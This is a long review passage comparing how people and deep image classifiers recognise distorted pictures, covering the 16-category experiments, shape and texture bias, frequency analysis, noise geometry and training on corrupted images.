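The Tübingen group wanted a task that suited both people and ImageNet networks. People don't naturally think in 1,000 classes; most would call a German shepherd a "dog". *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) therefore grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). A network's answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest total probability, so a network that split its probability between two breeds of dog could still be marked correct. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

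Each trial had four steps:

1. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze.
2. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of random noise, called a mask, replaced it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. Sixteen icons appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicked on one.

The brain sends signals both forwards and backwards between its visual areas, whereas the tested networks only pass information forwards. A mask shown straight after a picture interrupts much of the brain's backward signalling. This makes the task harder for people, but it also makes their visual processing more comparable to that of the networks.

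The study's 82,880 trials came from a small number of people. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, nearly all of them students, who each completed more than 1,000 trials after about ten minutes of practice. One participant was also an author. This design measures each person precisely but gives little information about how much people in general differ.

The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on the clean versions. That should have helped the networks, which makes the human lead on the distorted versions more impressive.

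### Where people led and where they did not

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, none of them specially trained on distortions.

| Manipulation | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | About equal |
| Opponent colours | Swaps each colour for its opposite at the same brightness | About equal |
| Low contrast | Moves all pixels towards mid-grey | People slightly ahead |
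| Power equalisation | Gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine patterns | People slightly ahead |
| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture | People slightly ahead |
| Uniform noise | Shifts each pixel by a random amount | People far ahead |
| Low-pass filter | Blurs the picture | People far ahead |
| High-pass filter | Keeps only fine detail | People far ahead |
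| Rotation | Turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | People far ahead |
| Eidolons (three kinds) | Scramble a picture so that it looks as if seen from the corner of the eye | People far ahead |

The group's 2017 paper, which covers some of the same human trials, gives exact accuracies for noise. All the pictures in that experiment, including those without noise, were greyscale and had 30% of their normal contrast. At the noise level in the table, each pixel shifts by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

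| Observer | Without noise | With noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

Without noise, VGG-16 was more than nine percentage points more accurate than people. Noise that lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points halved VGG-16's. People were more robust in this comparison, whether the drop in accuracy is measured as a difference or a ratio.

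Low contrast gave a different result, with VGG-16 roughly matching people's accuracy as contrast fell. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2017 that at 1% of normal contrast, people could only guess, but VGG-16 still got 17.5% right. A network receives the exact pixel values, so it can use differences that may be too faint for a person to see on a screen.

The networks also failed in a way that people did not. To measure it, the group calculated the entropy of the answers,

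$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that fall in category $i$. Entropy is 4 bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally often, 1 bit when the answers are split evenly between two categories, and 0 when every answer is the same. The test used each category equally often, so a good observer should stay near 4 bits. People did, even when they were often wrong. The networks' entropy fell as the distortions grew stronger. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, and with phase noise it favoured "dog" and "bird".

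The categories the networks favoured didn't match how often those categories appeared in training, and they changed from one distortion to another. The bias therefore can't be explained as a sensible fallback to the most common training categories when an image is unrecognisable. The researchers could spread the answers out by having the network choose partly at random, in proportion to its probabilities, but this greatly reduced its accuracy.

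Dodge and Karam objected that the 2017 comparison was unfair, because people may have seen distorted images before and the networks had not been fine-tuned on any. This objection is reasonable for blur and noise but weaker for eidolons and phase noise, which hardly anyone sees outside a laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues argued in their 2018 paper that people's success with such unfamiliar images shows that broad robustness is possible in principle.

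### Fourteen corruptions on a continuous scale

Shen, Hu and colleagues tested people on corruptions closer to ImageNet-C's in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024; final version 2025). Eight of the study's 14 corruptions are among ImageNet-C's 15: the three kinds of noise, defocus, glass and motion blur, frost and brightness. A ninth, Gaussian blur, is one of ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions. The study has no human results for zoom blur, snow, fog, contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation or JPEG compression.

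The 7,718 participants did the 16-category task online, with 200-millisecond viewing and a mask. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on clean ones, or about 16 per person, compared with more than 1,000 in a single Tübingen session. The design works well for estimating average human performance, but the participants had little time to get used to the task.

ImageNet-C's five severities are fixed settings of a program, and the same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Extra brightness may ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one. Shen and colleagues instead measured the damage to each picture with Visual Information Fidelity, or VIF, a formula that estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original is still available in the corrupted copy. They define visual change as

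$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\text{VIF})$$

which runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a picture with nothing left to see. In one of their examples, a barely visible layer of frost scores 0.005 and heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96. VIF does not suit corruptions that move parts of the picture around, so the method can't handle elastic transformation.

ImageNet-C has large gaps on this scale. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if at least 20 images fell in it. ImageNet-C's motion blur images covered 33% of the steps, and its brightness images covered 59%. Almost all of its Gaussian noise images had a visual change above 0.5, so the benchmark hardly tests mild noise. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one performed better when tested across the whole scale.

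For each corruption, the researchers plotted accuracy against visual change and fitted a smooth curve that never rises. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale. If $A^h$ is the area for people and $A^m$ the area for a model, their two scores are

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \text{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}$$

Here $A^{h>m}$ is the area between the curves where people are ahead, and $A^{m>h}$ is the area where the model is ahead. HMRI, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index, reaches 1 only if the model is at least as accurate as people at every point on the scale. MRSI, the Model Robustness Superiority Index, is above 0 if the model beats people anywhere.

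The study tested 21 networks, from AlexNet to DINOv2-giant, a large vision transformer that led the ImageNet-C leaderboard at the time. No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on either Gaussian or uniform noise. On Gaussian noise, the best three beat people only where visual change exceeded 0.85, when little of the picture was left. Vision transformers came closest to human performance overall, and the gaps between networks and people were largest for blur.

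The paper reports exact scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 on three corruptions. The human averages in the last column follow from these scores, because $A^m(1-\text{MRSI})$ is the area under both curves, and dividing it by HMRI gives $A^h$.

| Corruption | ResNet-50's average accuracy | HMRI | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 53.2% | 0.635 | about 84% |
| Glass blur | 46.8% | 0.569 | about 82% |
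| Frost | 42.9% | 0.521 | about 81% |

People outscored this network by 30 to 40 points. They averaged 81% over the whole range of frost, so frost lowered their accuracy by at most 19 points on average, even if they recognised every clean picture. This supports the assumption behind ImageNet-C for these three corruptions, although the benchmark's own images are spread differently along the scale.

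An HMRI below 1 doesn't by itself mean a large gap. A model loses credit wherever people are more accurate, even slightly, and can't regain it by being more accurate elsewhere. The average also gives every part of the scale equal weight, and people's accuracy declined only slowly until the damage was severe. With noise, their accuracy began to fall quickly at a visual change of about 0.8. Most of the scale therefore covers pictures that people find fairly easy. Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap was larger than a 2021 comparison by the Tübingen group had suggested, but part of the difference may come from this choice of scale.

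The best networks did match people on a separate measure of whether the answer stays the same after corruption. However, the human score on this measure is lowered by ordinary disagreement between people, because no participant saw the same photograph twice and the score therefore compares answers from different participants. A network's score isn't lowered in this way, since a network gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture.

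The human performance curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. Most networks, however, came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues suggest reusing human results among similar corruptions to save money. The overlapping curves make this plausible but don't prove that people respond identically to each corruption.

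### Children from the age of four

People might owe their robustness to decades of looking at things in rain, dusk and fog. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some saw pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, and others saw eidolons. (A third group took a test of whether they relied on shape or texture.)

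The researchers turned the 16-category task into a game in which each child trained as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The child then had unlimited time to point to an icon on a printed sheet, and an experimenter entered the answer.

Children aged four to six made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures. Relative to that starting point, noise reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced adults', and eidolons affected them only slightly more than adults. Their extra mistakes were concentrated in certain categories. They were nearly as good as adults at recognising airplanes and cars but recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. They seem to have still been learning some of the categories, though their robustness was already close to an adult's. They did better on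 distorted pictures than VGG-19 and a ResNeXt, both trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

Huber and colleagues also estimated how many "images" a child has seen. Their lowest estimate counts one image per minute awake, and their highest counts every fixation, each brief pause of the eyes, as a new image. By the highest estimate, adolescents aged 13 to 15 had seen about 779 million images. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion photographs, matched their accuracy on distorted pictures to within two points, but it had processed 7.2 billion images in training, counting repeats, which is about nine times as many.

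These estimates are rough. Successive glances at the same kitchen are not like separate photographs from the internet, and children also touch objects and walk around them. Children may be born with some of the robustness as a result of evolution, and the experiment could not test children under four. The adult baseline came from only three people in each experiment. To avoid discouraging the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. This favours people over networks, because it removes some pictures that people find hard but keeps those that only networks find hard.

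### Why "human level" is not one number

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect a person's score.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Viewing time | Mask | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, dog breeds | 15 | Online | Unlimited | No | 10 |
| Dodge and Karam, brief viewing | 8 | Laboratory | 100 ms | No | 8 |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 3 to 6 per experiment | Laboratory | 200 ms | Yes | 16 |
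| Huber and colleagues | 146 children, 9 adults | Schools and homes | 300 ms | Yes | 16 |
| Shen and colleagues | 7,718 | Online | 200 ms | Yes | 16 |

Longer viewing should raise people's accuracy, and a mask should lower it. None of these studies varied viewing time on the same pictures, so we can't tell from them by how much. Even within the 2018 Tübingen study, the researchers strengthened the mask for the second half of the experiments by multiplying its pixel values by four. People's results for blur and rotation therefore come from a slightly harder test than their results for noise.

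In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to match conditions as closely as possible and to state any remaining differences. In one of their case studies, a reported difference between people and machines disappeared once they made the conditions more equal. Researchers cannot match viewing time, however, because an ordinary network computes the same answer however long a picture is displayed.

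The right viewing time depends on the purpose of the comparison. A flash and a mask are suitable for studying the brain's first rapid pass over an image, the part of human vision most like these networks. They are less suitable for deciding whether software can replace a person who checks security footage, because that person can stare at a blurred frame for a minute and the masked results set the human standard too low.

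The choice of categories matters as much as the timing. Identifying dog breeds takes specialised knowledge as well as eyesight, which is why Dodge and Karam kept the example photographs on hand. People recognise undistorted elephants and flamingos nearly 100% of the time, so any loss of accuracy can be attributed to the distortion. The children's trouble with clocks would look like poor vision in an average over all 16 categories.

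Practice and the method of answering affect the score too. In the 2018 experiments, people failed to click in time on 1.9% of trials on average, and the researchers counted these as errors, although the person may have recognised the object. Funke and colleagues cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone's point that two systems with similar abilities can perform unequally because of unrelated limits, such as memory. Three of the Tübingen participants scored 2.7 points higher when they repeated the contrast experiment with pictures saved without JPEG compression. The lack of compression may explain this, but so may the extra practice.

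The Tübingen group prefers to test people in the laboratory, where it can control the screen, the viewing distance and, to some extent, people's attention. Online participants may sit too far from a dim laptop. This would usually lower the human score, so it is unlikely to explain the large human lead that Shen and colleagues found. Online studies can reach thousands of people, which makes them better for estimating an average.

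Some researchers measure a recognition threshold instead of accuracy. *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a conference abstract, reports the level of degradation at which people identified the right category as pictures gradually emerged from extreme blur or noise. Each condition had 20 participants. This threshold can be compared with a network's threshold, but not with a percentage from the 16-category task.

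## Why do networks fail on images that people can recognise?

In the Tübingen group's noise experiment, mild noise halved VGG-16's accuracy but cost people only about five points. There are four main explanations for why networks fail on pictures that people can still recognise:

- They rely on texture, while people rely on shape.
- They depend on fine detail that corruption easily disturbs.
- In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, their errors lie very close to correctly classified images.
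- They lack the visual experience and early visual processing that people have.

Most of the evidence comes from changing a network's training or input and measuring the effect, because looking inside a trained network doesn't settle the question. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) judged that neither heatmaps nor pictures of what activates a network's units explain its decisions well enough.

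### Texture and shape

A correct answer on an ordinary photograph doesn't show whether the classifier used shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their images has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin.

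They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which four ImageNet networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose one of the 16 everyday categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture:

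$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. BagNets are modified ResNets that classify a picture from small patches, without relating distant parts. With patches nine pixels wide, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If local patterns identify most objects, training does little to make a network learn outlines. Noise, rain and snow disrupt the patterns it relies on but leave the overall shape visible.

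Geirhos and colleagues reduced networks' bias towards texture by repainting the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the bias towards texture came from the training images, not the network's design. The network was also more robust to most distortions. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people are robust because they recognise objects by shape.

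Two of Geirhos and colleagues' own results fit this proposal poorly. The retrained network did worse than the ordinary one on blurred pictures, although blur preserves overall shape better than texture. They suggest this happened because the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network came to rely on sharp edges. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four original networks, at 42.9%, but it has a worse ImageNet-C score than ResNet-50 and lost more accuracy to noise than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The four networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the proposal.

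Some later models have a shape bias close to that of humans. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of up to 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text by gradually removing noise. To use Imagen as a classifier, they added noise to a picture and found which class name best helped the model remove it.

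| Observer | Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.1% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet repainted as paintings | 81% |
| ViT-22B | Billions of images | up to 87% |
| People | | 95.9% |
| Imagen | Hundreds of millions of captioned images | 99% |

Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or its texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still fail to recognise most shapes. For example, a network that follows shape on 10 images out of 100, follows texture on 2 and gives unrelated answers to the other 88 has a shape bias of 83%.

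### Does shape bias itself make a network robust?

Repainting photographs also makes the training images much more varied, and the variety alone could improve robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) therefore tried to raise shape bias without repainting. They used edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background and contain almost no texture.

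The networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on 20 ImageNet classes. One was trained only on ordinary photographs. Each of the others was trained first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows their answers to 100 conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias column is calculated from the published counts using the formula above.

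| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

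Training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most robust network had a shape bias of only 63%. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that repainting helps because it varies the pictures widely while keeping them fairly close to natural photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

The paper ranks the networks by their number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on repainted photographs, by 46 to 34. The usual formula reverses that order, giving 75% for edge maps and 94% for repainted photographs. The paper's conclusion holds with either measure, since neither ranks the networks in the order of their corruption accuracy.

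The experiment shows that a high shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't rule out that shape helps. Edge maps lack shading and colour as well as texture, and noise or blur can easily damage thin lines, so a network could rely on outlines and still be fragile. Larger tests with 200 classes and other network designs supported the main finding.

In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of the network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs, using one corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. The network had seen these corruptions in training, so the results aren't a fair measure of its robustness. But they suggest that the filters already extracted information that survives corruption and that the network gave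 it too little weight.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Much of an object's texture is fine detail, so researchers have also analysed the problem by the scale of the patterns in an image. Any greyscale picture is a sum of wave patterns, each made of smooth stripes with a particular width and direction. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one:

$$\hat X(u,v)=\sum_{x,y}X(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W+vy/H)}$$

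Here $X(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel, $W$ and $H$ are the picture's width and height, and $u$ and $v$ are the number of times the stripes repeat across and down the picture. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies are details such as fur, film grain and the sharpness of edges. Photographs contain far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones.

Networks can use detail that people barely see. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with the low frequencies removed. The networks reached 50% accuracy, although the remaining patterns were almost invisible to people. Networks also exceeded 30% accuracy on pictures with so little detail that they looked like blobs of colour.

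Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption changes by subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it overwhelms a photograph's weak high frequencies first. Fog mostly adds broad, cloudy patterns, which are low-frequency.

Contrast also mainly affects low frequencies, for a simple reason. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness $m$:

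$$C(X)=m+a(X-m),\qquad C(X)-X=-(1-a)(X-m)$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The difference is a faint negative of the picture itself, so its energy is at the same frequencies as the picture's, which are mostly low.

These measurements suggest why training on noise can reduce accuracy on fog and contrast. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to depend less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. Yin and colleagues tested this by training some ResNet-50s on noisy pictures and placing either a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, or a high-pass filter, which removes low ones, in front of others. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet images that their program corrupted in memory.

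| Images | Ordinary network | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

The low-pass filter helped with noise and blur but hurt accuracy on fog and contrast, and the high-pass filter did the opposite. This is good causal evidence, because the filters directly control which frequencies reach the network. But the low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise by only 4 points, while noise training raised it by nearly 25. Noise training must therefore do more than make a network ignore high frequencies, although another filter width might have helped more.

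Frequency also doesn't predict some results. Yin and colleagues made an artificial "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but with its waves combined at random. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures, with this noise added. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but less accurate on ImageNet-C-style fog at every severity. At the highest severity, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog evidently has some structure that its frequency content doesn't capture. Yin and colleagues also point out that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because most of the picture is in them.

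### The width of the human channel

People seem to use a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks on the 16-category task. They converted the photographs to greyscale, lowered their contrast to 20% and added noise limited to one octave, a range in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. They used seven such bands, from very broad patterns to very fine ones, and found how much noise in each band brought accuracy down to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the observer must rely on information in that band.

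They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these sensitivities and called the range it covers the observer's channel. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, at around 28 to 56 stripes across the picture. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves (roughly a fivefold range of frequencies) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (more than a sixtyfold range) for a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial attacks. Noise that people hardly notice can therefore affect frequencies that a network uses.

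This partly describes the problem instead of explaining it, because the researchers measured channel width by how much noise harms accuracy. Knowing that noise at many frequencies confuses a network doesn't tell us how the network came to depend on those frequencies.

Most of the networks had a shape bias of only 10% to 20%, while vision transformers and some convolutional networks trained on larger collections had higher values. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Channel width, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias.

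Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but they leave open whether the relationship is causal. Their adversarially trained networks showed the opposite pattern, because stronger training against attacks made them harder to fool but also widened their channels.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the causal question in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained both to classify pictures and to match activity in the human visual cortex. The more these networks relied on the human channel, the better they resisted adversarial attacks (rank correlation 0.98). The researchers then trained other networks to favour a chosen frequency band by randomly shifting the waves outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, which left only that band useful for recognising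 those pictures.

Favouring the human channel made networks easier to attack, and using more of the altered pictures strengthened the effect. Favouring low frequencies helped modestly at best, although it changed the networks' use of frequencies much more than matching brain activity had. Favouring both bands together also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues concluded that the shift in frequencies was probably a side effect of learning more brain-like representations, not the main source of the robustness.

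Their tests used adversarial attacks, so the results don't rule out a benefit for noise or fog. There is some evidence that changing how a network uses frequencies can help more generally. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) did this in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by adding a penalty during training, and accuracy on robustness tests improved. They also found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design.

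### Errors close to every image

In the geometric explanation, an image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the space has 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and corruption moves an image to another point. Ford and colleagues used this geometry to connect errors on noisy images with vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

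Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from a clean image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a random vector $\delta$ to the image. Only the part of $\delta$ that points directly at the boundary brings the image closer to it. If $w$ is the unit vector in that direction, the image crosses the boundary when $w\cdot\delta>d$.

The quantity $w\cdot\delta$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore

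$$\mu=P(w\cdot\delta>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, take noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise vector itself is much longer. Its typical length is

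$$\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 39$$

A random change of length 39 causes an error once in 100 tries, but a change about 170 times shorter, just over 0.23, always causes one if it points in exactly the right direction. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, the shorter change would alter each by less than a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Random noise is much less efficient because nearly all of its length points in directions that don't lead to the boundary.

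Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error may be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

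A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that doesn't need a flat boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For a given error rate on images with random noise, a flat decision boundary keeps the errors as far from those images as possible. A classifier therefore can't resist small attacks on noisy images unless it misclassifies very few of them when there is no attack.

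The argument explains why the two weaknesses occur together, but not why networks such as VGG-16 make so many errors on noisy images. The theorem applies to any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, including one as accurate as a person.

The link is also weaker for other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe contrast change, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. They also describe a network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but was no better on noise, which they attribute to a decision boundary that was far from flat.

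### Blurred infancy and early vision

Perhaps people are robust to image corruption because of what they see while their vision develops. Newborn babies have blurred vision. Children born with cataracts miss this stage if they have surgery later, because their vision is sharper than a newborn's when they first begin to see, and some of them go on to have trouble recognising faces. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) proposed that early blur teaches the visual system to combine information over larger areas.

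A convolutional network trained on blurred faces first and sharp ones later developed filters that combined information from larger areas than those of a network trained on sharp faces from the start. It also coped better with a range of image resolutions. Whether early blur has the same effect in children is uncertain, because children who miss it due to cataracts also go without normal sight for months or years.

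Adults see blur too, at the edges of their vision and whenever an object is out of focus. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. These networks were more sensitive to shape, more robust to several kinds of noise and better at predicting the brain's responses to objects. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gradually changed the sharpness, contrast and colour of the pictures during training, following measurements of human vision from infancy to adulthood. Their networks also relied more on shape and were more robust to corruptions.

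*Better Models Through Worse Images* shows that the robustness of AlexNet and VGG-19 depends heavily on the type of corruption in their training images. Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving robustness to both blur and noise. Noise training helped strongly with noise and a little with blur, while training on snow, fog and rain helped much less. Training on any of these corruptions brought the networks' recognition thresholds closer to people's, and noise training brought them closest.

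Everyday experience alone doesn't easily explain this result, since people often see rain and fog but rarely see pure Gaussian noise. The researchers suggest that the strength of the damage matters more than its realism, because networks trained on mild noise gained about as little as those trained on weather. The comparison also favours noise and blur training, because the tests used only noise and blur, and weather was the only one of these training sets that didn't include a corruption from the test.

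Huber and colleagues found that young children are almost as robust as adults, so any necessary experience must come early, and some of the robustness may be innate. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues built some early visual processing into a network instead of training it. They replaced the first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process images. The model has filters for stripes of various widths and directions and adds random variation like that of real neurons. These networks were more robust to adversarial attacks and common corruptions.

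The benefit doesn't seem to depend on having a channel as narrow as a person's. Subramanian and colleagues studied 76 networks, including one of this type, and all of them had a channel more than twice as wide as the human one.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together. Texture and high frequencies overlap, and early experience could determine how much a visual system relies on either. The geometric argument is compatible with all of them because it starts from a given error rate in noise, whatever causes the errors. However, Mummadi and colleagues' results contradict the stronger claim that raising shape bias is enough to make a network robust to corruption, and Shao and colleagues' results contradict the stronger claim that using the human channel protects a network from attack.

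Researchers have tested the texture, frequency and experience explanations by intervention, but most interventions change several things at once. Training on repainted photographs raises shape bias but also makes the training set more varied. Blurring photographs removes texture and high frequencies together. Yin and colleagues used filters to isolate frequency better, and found that it affects which corruptions cause errors but accounts for only part of the gain from noise training. The evidence on human development comes from networks and from children with cataracts, because researchers cannot ethically assign babies to grow up with sharper or blurrier vision.

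The best-supported cause is that ordinary training uses a limited range of images. Changing only the training images altered both shape bias and robustness in networks of the same design. The frozen-filter experiment also suggests that a standard network already extracts much of the information it needs, but that training on clean photographs does little to make it use that information.

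## Can training on altered images close the gap?

A network trained on corrupted images can beat people at classifying them, as long as the test uses the same corruption. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2018 on the 16-category task. They built ResNet-50s with 16 outputs, one per category, and trained each from scratch on a single kind of image, such as images with blur, rotation or uniform noise. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. A standard network can therefore learn to handle strong noise or blur through standard training, given enough examples.

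Training on one distortion rarely helped networks with others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. In some cases, a network trained on one distortion did worse on another than a network trained only on ordinary colour photographs.

The group then trained two networks, one on everything except uniform noise and the other on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight kinds of image they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained specifically on the missing noise gets more than 70%. Because images can be distorted in endless ways, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that training on distortions could be enough by itself.

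### Noise that transfers and noise that doesn't

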